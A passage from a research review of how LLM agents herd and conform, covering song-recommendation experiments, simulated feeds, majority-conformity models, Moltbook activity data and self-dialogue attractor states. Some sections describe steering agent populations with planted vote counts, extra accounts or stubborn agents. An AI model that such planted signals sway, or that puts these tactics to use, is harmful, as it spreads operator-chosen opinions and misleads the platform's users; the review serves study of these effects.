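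With 13 models, it is hard to say what drives this. The three highest scorers are all reasoning models, but they are also newer than most of the others and were trained differently. Comparing models with similar scores doesn't settle it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, stayed much closer to its independent choices than DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored two points higher. But GPT-5 nano, also a reasoning model, strayed much further from its independent choices than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is not a reasoning model. GPT-4o stayed about as close to its independent choices as Haiku did, with less than half Haiku's score.

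The researchers expect better models to herd less on simple tasks like this one, but they are less optimistic about harder tasks. Tasks may get harder as models get more capable, so models may still often be unsure of their answers. Real systems can also put much more pressure on an agent than a number beside a song title does. Other agents can argue with it, its instructions can reward agreement, and a group can penalise dissent. The experiment included none of these pressures, so this part is a conjecture.

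Some of the earlier work they review also found that models conform more when they are uncertain and when the task is difficult. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) compared 23 models and found that most remedies that made a model resist wrong peers also made it ignore correct ones. Reasoning helped models both resist wrong peers and accept correct ones on questions they could work out themselves, but the trade-off remained on two harder sets of factual and scientific questions. This roughly fits the idea that reasoning helps only when a model has information to reason from.

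A small pilot suggests that capable agents can also fail together without copying each other. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides, with a point for everyone on the less crowded side. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small and noisy advantage, but when Pro agents made up 55% of the group, they did worse than the weaker ones because they tended to make the same choice. Giving each agent a private random number to break the tie did not restore the advantage, since few agents based their choices on the number. The agents saw which side had won earlier rounds but not how others were choosing, so the matching choices came from sharing a model rather than from herding in the sense used here.

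### From songs to feeds

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the experiment because the two groups did different tasks. The agents read lyrics, had to pick exactly four songs, and recommended them to others. People listened to music, sampled as much as they liked (the median was one song), and downloaded songs for themselves. Hashemi and colleagues say a human experiment with their materials would be needed to rule out these differences as explanations, and nobody has run one yet. The comparisons between models, and between worlds with and without counts, don't depend on the human data.

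The question of which song is best also has no right answer. An agent deciding what to recommend has some reason to care what others recommended, so moving away from its independent choice is not automatically a mistake. It is harder to defend different worlds settling on different songs. Once later agents mostly copy earlier ones, a count of 300 carries little more information than the first 30 choices did, but it looks like much stronger evidence.

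Hashemi and colleagues ran each world on a single model, so they did not test mixtures like Moltbook's. A mixture might weaken a cascade if the models tend to choose differently, or strengthen it if weaker models copy the stronger models' early choices. The songs also stayed available to every agent, while a post on a busy feed may drop out of the newest items within a minute. This kind of cascade is therefore most likely where popular posts stay visible, as under Moltbook's Hot and Top sort orders.

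The models are also no longer the newest. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the current leader, released in November 2026, a score of 65. This isn't directly comparable with Claude Sonnet 4.6's 48, because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the index's tests in October. But the gap in capability is large, and if the trend in the song experiment continued, current models would herd less on the same task.

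A study with a newer model partly supports this. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) had 1,000 agents on GPT-5.6 Sol choose which of 114 economics papers to read in full. Artificial Analysis scored this model at 47 in September, when the leading models scored 53, though Chupilkin ran it at a low reasoning setting. Each agent saw every abstract and could choose as many papers as it liked. In five communities of 100 agents each, agents saw how often earlier agents in their community had chosen each paper. In five other communities of the same size, they did not.

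Agents that saw counts chose fewer papers, 14.3 on average compared with 17.3, and concentrated on a smaller set of favourites. But the overall ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between the two conditions. About 11% of selections would have to move for two communities with counts to match, compared with 7% for two communities without counts. Most of that small gap remains after adjusting for the shorter lists. In the song experiment, the corresponding average across 13 models was 57% with a sorted list. The newer model can't be credited with all of the improvement, because an abstract gives much more information about a paper than a title does about a song, and Chupilkin's agents did not have to leave anything out.

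Chupilkin's second experiment, which had a less reassuring result, used 20 papers of middling appeal and 20 new communities of ten agents each. In each community, a random half of the 20 papers started with five fake selections, and everything else started at zero. Agents chose the papers with a head start 60% of the time, but chose the same papers only 14% of the time when they started at zero. The gap was no smaller among the last five agents than among the first five.

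These two results are consistent if the agents rely on the counts in both experiments. When every count starts at zero, the first agents choose papers the model generally tends to pick, so the counts steer later agents towards papers they would probably have chosen anyway. False counts steer them towards different papers. A population of agents can therefore look stable from one run to the next and still be easy to steer. An operator could use extra accounts to create such false counts on a feed, although five votes would stand out less there than in Chupilkin's communities, where every other paper began at zero.

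## Simulated feeds: the effects of position, likes and redesign

The song experiment left out most of what happens on a social platform, and generative-agent simulations reproduce more of it. In these simulations, language model agents take the place of users, read posts from an artificial feed, and decide whether to like, repost, comment or follow. Researchers have used them to test whether a post's position or its likes draw agents to it, when a majority can keep agents on a side that goes against their own leanings, and what changes when a platform orders its feed differently.

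### How to build an artificial feed

These simulations developed from agent-based models, in which simulated people follow simple fixed rules. In the best-known one, from the early 1970s, Thomas Schelling showed that people with only mild preferences about their neighbours can end up strongly segregated. A generative simulation replaces the rules with a language model.

The researcher first gives each agent a persona, often based on survey data or real profiles, and fills the platform with starting posts. At each step, the software activates some of the agents, selects a feed for each and carries out the actions the model chooses, much as Chirper does.

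A simulation logs every post an agent saw, including those it passed over, whereas researchers never knew which posts an agent on Chirper had seen. They can also change one feature of a simulation, for example by hiding the likes, and run a similar population again, which live platforms rarely let outsiders do.

The drawback is that the researcher's own settings can determine how strong a loop is. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), the software ranks posts with a score adapted from Reddit's. For a post with at least one net like, it is

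score = log₁₀(likes − dislikes) + (time of posting in seconds) / 800

A tenfold increase in net likes therefore raises a post's score as much as being 800 seconds newer. The software then adds separate random noise to each agent's scores so that the agents don't all herd onto one dominant post, and gives each agent the 20 highest-scoring posts. The noise is so large that a post with 1,000 net likes outranks an equally old post with one like only about 65% of the time. Popularity could have only a weak effect on ranking in that simulation, whatever the agents' own tendencies.

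### Position or likes?

*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a feed experiment modelled on Moltbook. Agents browse 48 items and decide which to endorse. The software reshuffles the items before every visit, and the agents keep no memory. They see no likes in one condition, likes from earlier agents in another, and likes planted by the researchers in a third.

Agents endorsed almost nothing outside the first few slots and ignored items far down the list even when these had many likes. Within the first few slots, an item with any likes did better than an item with none, but additional likes had no systematic effect. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that position determines which items an agent considers, and that likes only affect its choice among those.

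This experiment is hard to evaluate. It takes up about a page of a paper on research methods, and the manuscript behind it was unpublished. Pierucci and colleagues do not name the models or report the number of agents or the size of any effect.

The result also doesn't show that position causes herding. Because the software reshuffled the feed, each agent had different items at the top, so a preference for the top would have led them to choose different items. Position can make agents converge only if they see items in the same order, as agents on Moltbook do when they fetch the Hot list at about the same time. In that case, a few early likes could move a post into the positions that agents consider. But if one like influences agents as much as a hundred, the displayed counts would have little direct effect on their choices among the top posts once most of those posts have a like.

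In the song experiment, Hashemi and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Most models had little position bias, and only GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B modestly preferred songs at the top. Since agents herded even when the list was in random order, they must have been picking popular songs from far down the list.

The choice of model probably doesn't explain all of this, because a third study also used GPT-4o mini. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) showed 13,835 agents a feed of 40 real tweets at each of 20 steps. In the unmodified feed, the first three posts received 70% of all likes, comments, reposts and follows, compared with the 7.5% they would have received from an even spread.

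The researchers then added two news posts to the feed. Placing them at random positions raised agents' engagement with news from 0.03 actions per step to 0.23, while placing them first and third raised it to 1.62. Adding four news posts at random positions raised it to only 0.36, and showing the original two under celebrities' names raised it to 0.35.

So the same model had a modest preference for the top in one task and an overwhelming one in another. The tasks differed in several ways:

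| | Song experiment | Li and colleagues | Pierucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 48 short titles | 40 full posts | 48 items, length not reported |
| Choices per visit | exactly four | any number | not reported |
| Persona | demographics and two favourite genres | age, gender and education | not reported |
| Memory | none | up to five earlier steps | none |
| Preference for the top | slight or absent in most models | very strong | very strong |

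The required number of choices may matter a lot. An agent that must name the four titles it most wants to read has to compare titles across the list, but one that may respond to any number of posts can stop after the first few.

Input length is another possible explanation. The 48 titles total fewer than 200 words, while 40 tweets with authors, times and counts are much longer, and language models tend to use long inputs unevenly. Li and colleagues suspect this effect in their own results and warn against taking the size of the position effect literally. Their agents' prompts also included recent feeds and the agents' actions on them. An agent that had liked the top posts before could therefore have repeated the pattern, creating a small feedback loop through memory. Memory can't be the whole explanation, since Pierucci's agents had none.

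The personas may matter too. A taste for jazz gives an agent a reason to pick a title from anywhere in the list, but an age and a level of education give it little basis for choosing which tweet to like. *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for this, since agents with structured profiles chose more consistently across positions than agents whose profile was only a raw history of past choices.

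Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the model fixed and changing the quota, the length of the items and the persona one at a time. Hashemi and colleagues propose another test, putting the least popular songs first. Agents that favour the top of the list would then pick unpopular songs, while agents that follow popularity would pick from the bottom.

Until someone runs such tests, neither result transfers easily to Moltbook. Wilson and colleagues' agents there had to pick three of 25 full posts, so their task combined the quota of the song task with the longer text of the feed tasks. A strong position effect would not be unique to agents. *The Ranking Effect* (2025), an experiment with people, found that the top post in a feed drew a disproportionate share of attention regardless of its content.

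### Feed length and stated norms

In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the feed and the prompt's description of how other users typically respond. They simulated 558 agents on a small Qwen model, with profiles and follower links taken from real users of Weibo, a Chinese counterpart of X. The platform started with 50 real posts about the AI company DeepSeek. At each visit, an agent saw three posts from accounts it followed, plus about 4, 7, 15 or 30 chosen by an algorithm. One version of the prompt described liking as the typical response, a second described reposting as typical, and a third didn't describe any response as typical.

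Agents read 73% to 98% of posts without responding, depending on the condition. They were less likely to respond to any one post in a longer feed. For a post with no earlier engagement and no stated norm, the estimates imply that the chance of a response fell from about 5.8% in the shortest feed to 1.7% in the longest, which lowers p in the formula R = n × p by a factor of 3.5. But the longest feed also showed each visitor almost five times as many posts, which raises n. The expected number of responses per visit would then rise slightly, from about 0.4 to 0.55, and be spread over many more posts.

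Popular posts drew many more responses. In the shortest feed without a norm, a one-unit increase in the logarithm of a post's earlier engagement was associated with 102 times the odds of a response. This figure probably greatly overstates the effect of earlier engagement. Peng and colleagues let likes and reposts accumulate naturally instead of assigning them at random, and their regression does not adjust for the content of the post. As with upvotes and comments on Moltbook, some posts may have drawn both more engagement and more responses because they were more appealing from the start.

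The stated norms are better evidence because the researchers controlled them. Without a norm, agents almost always responded with a like or a quote, and reposts made up less than 2% of responses. When the prompt described reposting as typical, that share rose to 62% in the shortest feed and 83% in the longest. This matters for feedback because a repost puts a new post into other agents' feeds, whereas a like only changes a number. One sentence in a prompt can therefore determine whether a discussion can spread. The prompt without a norm isn't neutral, since it leaves the model's tendency to like posts in place.

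The reposting norm also changed how agents used popularity. The link between popularity and responding was somewhat weaker in the longest feed than in the shortest when agents had no norm, but much stronger when they had the reposting norm. Peng and colleagues tested only one small model, so other models may combine these signals differently.

### When a majority holds agents in place

Likes are an indirect sign of what other agents think. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) showed agents each other's opinions directly. Each of 50 agents held one of two opinions, such as "cats" or "dogs". At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and did not see their own previous opinion.

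Let m be the balance of opinion in the group:

m = (agents for A − agents for B) / all agents

It is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. For almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described the agents' choices well:

chance of choosing A = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's leaning towards A. If β is large, a small majority can sway most agents. If h is large, agents choose A even when most others support B.

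With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 69% of the time, so the group moves towards A. But if more than about 72% of the agents start with B, conformity outweighs each agent's leaning towards A, and the group settles at about 94% for B, where it can stay for a very long time.

A group can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the leaning, ignoring its sign, is below

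√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. With β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, as did about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers also started groups on the wrong side of 20 random pairs per model, and the formula correctly separated the groups that stayed there from the ones that returned.

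De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck state collective misalignment, meaning that the group supports the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even split. This is much narrower than misalignment with human values, and some of the pairs of options were harmless, such as pizza and pasta.

They also tested whether a temporary majority could have a permanent effect, by adding stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. In one run with Gemma 3 27B, 35 stubborn agents moved the group of 50 from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification", and the group stayed there after the stubborn agents left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, the theoretical tipping point is about 20 stubborn agents for 50 ordinary ones. De Marzo and colleagues report that for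 some pairs of opinions, fewer than 10% were enough.

This set-up makes conformity unusually easy. The prompt contained the other agents' opinions and almost nothing else, so an agent had little other reason to choose one side. Agents on a real feed also read arguments, and they see only some of the posts. But an agent responds to the majority it sees, so a small group of accounts could look like a majority by posting more often or having their posts ranked higher.

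The researchers also say that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, but in the song experiment the higher-scoring models herded less. Both could be true, because De Marzo and colleagues ran their models with reasoning off or at its minimum, while the three highest scorers in the song experiment were all reasoning models.

An experiment with written posts found weaker effects. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, had groups of 12 agents write short posts about platform policy over six rounds. Some groups saw only the topic, while others also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the agents' own likes. By the last round, agents in the groups with a feed used slightly more similar words. On a scale where 0 means no shared vocabulary and 1 means the same words in the same proportions, the difference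 was 0.008 for four small open models and 0.011 for three larger ones. Agents who began opposed to or in favour of a policy change did not reliably abandon their view in both sets of models. The comparison can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of seeing other posts.

Usman and Williamson then added accounts that argued for one side. Four such accounts were not reliably more persuasive than one when each agent saw the same number of their posts. In De Marzo's experiment, every stubborn agent added another visible opinion to the list, so adding them always increased exposure. If persuasion depends on exposure, extra accounts help an operator mainly by getting its message seen more often.

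### Six ways to redesign a feed

Some researchers use agents in place of people to test changes to social media before anyone tries them on real users. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated 500 users with GPT-4o mini, using personas from a survey of American voters. At each of 10,000 steps, one agent could post about a news story, repost something or follow another account. Its feed had five posts from accounts it followed and five from other accounts. In choosing the second five, the software favored posts with many reposts.

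The simulation produced three familiar problems. About 92% of agents' ties were within their own party, for an average score of −0.84 on an index where −1 means only same-party ties and 0 means an equal number of ties within and across parties. Ten percent of posts received 90% of all reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of about 0.1.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, averaging the results for each over five runs. The first four affected only the five posts from accounts that the agent did not follow.

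| Change | Followers of the top account | Reposts of the top post | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | – |
| Newest posts first | 56 | 57 | Partisan users gained a larger advantage |
| Fewer highly reposted posts | 132 | 121 | No measurable effect on party ties or the partisan advantage |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | 181 | Little change |
| More empathetic and reasoned posts | 168 | 180 | More ties across parties and a smaller partisan advantage, but attention slightly more unequal overall |
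| Hidden repost and follower counts | 190 | 169 | More following and reposting |
| Hidden biographies | 192 | 200 | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm or any ranking by engagement. The evidence for this has to come from the version that showed the newest posts first, because reposts influenced half of the feed in the basic version. With the newest posts first, agents followed their own party about as much as in the basic version, so ranking by engagement was not necessary for that. But the top account had almost three quarters fewer followers. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every account has the same number and close to 1 if one account has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. Ranking by reposts therefore caused much of the inequality, although a good deal remained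 without it.

The larger partisan advantage under chronological order is harder to explain. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more when the rest of the feed is ordinary, but they did not test this. As a side effect, hiding the counts raised the share of follow decisions that ended in a follow from 74% to 82%. This is easier to understand, because the agents' stated reasons show that they often used follower counts to judge who was worth following, and low counts had apparently put them off.

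Small differences between the versions may be due to chance. Across the five basic runs, the party index ranged from −0.89 to −0.74, and the correlation between partisanship and followers ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. The fall in inequality under chronological order is far too large to be chance, but the improvement in the party index from promoting empathetic posts, to an average of −0.74, is less certain. The researchers also deliberately used extreme versions of each change, and they regard the effects as upper limits on what a real platform could achieve.

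### Do simulated users behave like people?

The same two researchers had already published a critical review of this kind of simulation, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025). They found that many studies relied only on someone's judgement that the agents seemed believable, and that even the most rigorous studies did not adequately show that their output was accurate enough for its purpose. In the title of the 2026 journal version, they call validation "the central challenge" for the field.

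They argue that language models may make an old problem worse. Anyone can read the rules in a traditional agent-based model, but nobody can fully explain why a language model reposted something. Language models also tend to exaggerate the stereotypes of the groups they imitate. And their training data may already describe the pattern that a simulation is supposed to explain. GPT-4o mini was presumably trained on many descriptions of American echo chambers, so when its Republican agents follow Republicans, it may be repeating those descriptions.

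*Can We Fix Social Media?* answers part of this objection. Larooij and Törnberg aimed to find mechanisms that could produce the known problems of real platforms, not to reproduce a platform in detail, and they present their results as a starting point. They also repeated the basic simulation with Llama and DeepSeek-R1 and got the same general patterns, so a quirk of GPT-4o mini probably doesn't explain them. The patterns could still come from stereotypes that all three models learned from similar text.

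A better approach is to check a simulated effect against an experiment with people, as Li and colleagues did for the news posts they added at random positions. In an earlier field experiment on YouTube, raising the share of news in people's recommendations by 12 percentage points increased the share of news in what they watched by 16.3 points, a ratio of 1.36. In the simulation, the ratio was 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

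This is close, but the test is easy to pass. Agents that responded to posts at random would score 1, because news would make up the same share of their responses as of their feed. Moving news to the top had by far the largest effect, but Li and colleagues found no comparable human experiment for it, and it is the result that the conflict over position puts most in doubt. The wider field hasn't settled on better tests either. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes validation methods as "nascent" and notes that most studies that compare variety find less among agents than among people. Too little variety could make a simulated population converge more easily than a human one.

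Simulated agents' resemblance to people matters much less if the aim is to understand a platform like Moltbook, where the users are agents. The simulation should then be compared with the platform's own records. Pierucci and colleagues include this comparison as the last stage of their proposed method, but they do not report one for their feed experiment. A fair test would need agents running on a mixture of models, with personas from many operators and memory files that persist for weeks. It would also need the platform's real ranking instead of a random shuffle, because the order of the feed is what agents on Moltbook have in common.

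## Moltbook over eight months: which discussions grow and which die

Moltbook's own records, which cover discussions outside an experiment, show that more than half of posts never get a comment. Large discussions grow because many agents answer the same post, and only rarely because agents keep answering each other. By contrast, when software forces two models to take turns, their conversations can go on for days and often drift towards the same few themes.

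### From launch to October

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it on 10 March for an undisclosed sum. Agents can post, reply, vote, follow each other and subscribe to submolts. Approval from other agents adds to an author's karma, a running total of points. Every new agent joins five default submolts, including General and Introductions.

Moltbook grew very fast at first. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, counted 44 posts on 28 January, about 400 the next day, and about 7,400 on 30 January, along with 57,600 comments. Agents created 4,464 submolts on 30 January alone. By the next morning there were 4,532 submolts, but only 486 had any posts, and the General submolt had 68% of all posts.

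*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) has the longest record of Moltbook. Two of the three researchers also worked on the conformity experiment with 50 agents. They collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments, written by 184,909 agents between 27 January and 6 October. Moltbook listed about 2.9 million registered agents in June, so most accounts have never written anything.

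The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell more than tenfold. By October, agents were writing about 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, and only a few tens of new agents joined each day. From June onwards, the researchers' software caught about 85% of new posts in real time, but that gap is far too small to explain the fall in active agents.

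With fewer than 12,400 agents active in a week, 10,000 posts a day is an average of more than five posts per agent per week. A small number of accounts probably write most of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in the platform's first weeks, the median agent made four contributions, while the two most active made more than 900,000 each. Both of those totals far exceed what the cap of 100 comments a day in Moltbook's instructions would allow.

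### Many silent posts and a few very large discussions

De Marzo and colleagues removed posts that spam bots had flooded with comments. Of the remaining 4.16 million posts, only 1.83 million (44%) had any comments. Holtz found that in Moltbook's first days, 94.6% of posts had at least one comment, and the median wait for the first one was 24 seconds.

The sizes of the discussions that did start have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. For posts with at least 100 comments, De Marzo and colleagues fitted this rule:

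share of posts with k comments ∝ k^−2.22

Under this rule, about 43% of discussions that reach 100 comments also reach 200, and 6% reach 1,000. Studies of Reddit report exponents of about 1.7 to 1.9. With an exponent of 1.8, 57% of such discussions would reach 200 comments and 16% would reach 1,000. Over the full eight months, though, the very largest discussions on Moltbook are even rarer than the fitted rule predicts, and a lognormal curve describes them better.

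Heavy tails are often a sign that popularity feeds on itself, and copying can produce them among agents. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied thousands of agents that used a small public wiki in June 2026 to help each other pass a timed test. A simple model in which agents copied what they could see reproduced the heavy-tailed distribution of agents per page. Moltbook's record, unlike the wiki's, does not show what was visible to each agent before it wrote. A heavy tail on Moltbook could arise without any copying if posts differ widely in appeal or in how many accounts an operator points at them.

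### Votes lag behind comments

On Moltbook, a discussion's upvotes grow on average as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a discussion with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes. On Reddit, upvotes grow roughly in proportion to comments.

De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations and rejected all of them:

- Large discussions might attract more downvotes. But downvotes were only 0.3% of all votes, and subtracting them left the exponent at 0.79.
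- Votes might follow the author's standing instead of the discussion. But the exponent stayed below 1 among authors with similar karma, and also among authors with similar numbers of followers.
- Votes might stop arriving before comments do. But 99.4% of upvotes and 98.3% of comments arrived within a day, counting from those a post had after three days, and the exponent was below 1 at every age they checked.
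- Arguments might produce replies without approval. But the exponent was slightly lower in discussions with more agreement than disagreement, the opposite of what this would predict.

They did not test repeat commenting. An agent can comment on a post many times but presumably upvote it only once. If larger discussions contain more repeat comments per agent, upvotes will grow more slowly than comments even if every participant approves of the post.

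When a discussion was ten times as large, its author had on average 23% less karma and 66% more followers. Established authors therefore have at most a modest advantage in drawing comments. Karma predicts upvotes much better than it predicts comments, with a rank correlation of 0.48, but part of that correlation is automatic because karma is made up of past approval.

Upvotes are still distributed extremely unequally. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes and 0.601 for posts in a sample of Moltbook's first twelve days. Accounts that joined early had many more upvotes, which could be a rich-get-richer effect, but they had also had more time to collect them.

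### How quickly attention fades

De Marzo and colleagues measured how discussions slow down by calculating the percentage increase in each post's comment count over the previous half hour, then averaging it across posts of the same age. This growth rate fell roughly as 1/t, where t is the post's age, as an earlier study had found for Twitter. If it fell exactly as 1/t, a ten-hour-old discussion would grow at a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old one.

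The fitted exponent was −1.23, so a discussion's growth rate falls to about a seventeenth when its age increases tenfold. Over long periods, a discussion with this exponent levels off, whereas one whose growth rate falls exactly as 1/t keeps growing, but ever more slowly.

The curves looked much the same for posts from each month between February and August, even as the number of active agents collapsed. One possible reason is that posting fell too, so each post still had a similar number of readers. Most posts stopped getting comments within a few hours, but a small fraction still got them days later.

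### Wider, not deeper

Reply depth is 1 for a comment on the post, 2 for a reply to that comment, and so on. Published depth figures for Moltbook look inconsistent, mostly because they measure different things. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) gives another figure and covers Moltbook's first week. Its archive is missing almost 42 hours of comments, and nearly all the comments it has date from 2 to 4 February, so it hardly overlaps with Holtz's data.

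| Source | Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | average depth of a comment | 1.07 |
| Eziz | mostly 2–4 February | average depth of the deepest comment in a thread | 1.38 |
| De Marzo and colleagues | January–October | median depth of the deepest comment, in threads with 25–99 comments | 3 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | January–early March | deepest comment in any thread | 48 |

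The rise from Holtz's average depth of 1.07 to De Marzo's median of 3 is no evidence that conversations got deeper after January, because the same thread can fit both figures. Suppose a thread has 30 comments, of which 28 answer the post, one answers a comment, and one answers that reply. The average depth is (28 × 1 + 2 + 3) / 30 = 1.1, but the deepest comment is at depth 3. De Marzo and colleagues report that the depth distribution had one peak at launch and later had two, which suggests that something changed, but they give no monthly depth figures.

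Conversations on Moltbook are shallow by all of these measures except the depth of the single deepest thread. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) gives typical mean depths of 2 to 4 for human threads.

Eziz's data supply the separate reply ratios for posts and comments that the simple arithmetic of reply loops lacked. In threads with at least one comment, a post drew 5.57 direct replies on average. A comment on the post drew 0.153, and a reply to such a comment drew only 0.008. The expected number of comments in a thread is then

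5.57 × (1 + 0.153 + 0.153 × 0.008) ≈ 6.43

which matches the observed average, as it should, since the ratios come from the same threads. Almost 87% of these comments answer the post directly. Holtz found even fewer nested replies in the first days, when 93.5% of comments went unanswered. With ratios this far below 1, a chain of replies is almost certain to end within a step or two.

Larger discussions have the same shape. In a critical branching process, where each reply draws exactly one further reply on average, a discussion four times as large is typically about twice as deep and twice as wide. (Width is the largest number of comments at any one depth.) De Marzo and colleagues found that depth grew only as the number of comments to the power 0.1, and width as the power 1.1, so a discussion four times as large was only about 15% deeper but more than four times as wide. This is strong evidence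 that reply chains did not produce the larger discussions, at least up to the 99 comments that the analysis covers. The posts that started these discussions attracted more direct replies, probably because more agents saw the posts or because those who saw them were more likely to respond.

### Do popular posts feed on their own popularity?

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that a few posts stay active for a long time through "self-reinforcing engagement cascades". The song experiment makes this plausible, since agents there followed visible counts even when the list was in random order. On Moltbook, early votes could move a post up the Hot list, where more agents would see it and reply to it directly, producing wide, shallow discussions like those in the data. But an unusually appealing post, a pinned post, or a post that one operator promotes with many accounts would produce the same shape.

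The timing data can't separate these causes. De Marzo's team recorded most posts about once a day, and the median post already had 90% of its final votes and comments at the first recording. Any loop between votes and visibility would mostly have finished by then. The team also counted a post as active until its last comment within 30 days, so a post with a dozen comments on its first day and one on day 20 counts as active for 20 days, even though it had no comments in between.

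The more serious problem is that the analysis leaves out posts flagged as flooded. De Marzo and colleagues ran two tests for flooding on posts with at least five stored comments. One flags posts where fewer than half of the comments have unique text, and the other flags posts with fewer than one different author for every five comments. The tests caught only 0.8% of all posts (33,578), but these held about 10 million comments, around half of all those collected. Many had suspiciously round comment totals, such as 505 or 1,005, which the researchers attribute to the platform's rate limits.

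Removing these posts makes sense for a study of ordinary discussion, and much of the repetition probably came from scripts. In the first days, 34.1% of all messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates accounted for 16.1%. One template, an advertisement for a Trump-themed cryptocurrency, appeared 2,050 times. Holtz found very little overlap in wording among messages that were not exact duplicates, whereas agents imitating each other would probably have produced many near-copies.

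But the filter could also remove genuine runaway loops. Two agents stuck answering each other would produce a discussion with only two authors, which would fail the author test after 11 comments. If failing one test is enough for removal, as the description seems to imply, the filter would delete the discussion even if every message in it was new. Holtz could not tell whether some of the repeated phrases in the first days came from coordinated spam or from a model stuck repeating itself.

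The analyses of thread shape and timing also leave out every discussion with 100 or more comments, because the platform returns at most 100 comments per request and stored copies of longer threads may be incomplete. Only 0.49% of posts have that many comments, but they account for about 62% of all comments.

The two exclusions must overlap a great deal. The 33,578 flagged posts could hold at most 3.3 million comments if each had fewer than 100, so at least 6.7 million of the 10 million flagged comments must be in large discussions. That is more than half of the roughly 12 million comments in those discussions. This assumes that both percentages refer to the same total. Outside the flagged posts, between 20% and 60% of comments are in the large discussions that these analyses omit. The evidence on timing and structure therefore describes typical discussions quite well but provides very little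 information about viral ones, where a self-reinforcing cascade is most likely.

### When two models must keep answering

In laboratory conversations between two models, software usually passes each message to the other model and requires a reply. Every message has one reader, which always replies, so the reply ratio is exactly 1. The conversation can't die out or branch, and any tendency the models share has many turns in which to build up.

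*System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes the best-known example, in which Anthropic connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 with minimal instructions, such as telling them they had complete freedom. In at least 90% of conversations, they soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other at length, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. In 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times each. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

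Anthropic calls this end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations repeatedly settle into, and reports that it did not train the model to reach it. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role. One proposed explanation is that each instance returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth and curiosity, so a small bias grows with every turn.

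When Anthropic let the instances end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. They had usually reached the philosophy and gratitude by then, but not the spiritual phase. If each turn had the same chance of being the last, an average of seven turns would correspond to a reply ratio of about 0.86. That is below 1, but more than five times the ratio for comments on posts in Eziz's data.

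Newer models do this too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the spiritual or symbolic phases before the halfway point of a dialogue and stayed in them. Some other dialogues never reached those phases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged the phase of every dialogue, including its own.

The end state varies by model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They converted the messages into vectors and compared where the conversations ended. When models debated copies of themselves, each model's conversations ended in a distinct region of the vector space, whatever the topic. The same thing happened when they assigned no sides, so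 the debate roles were not the cause.

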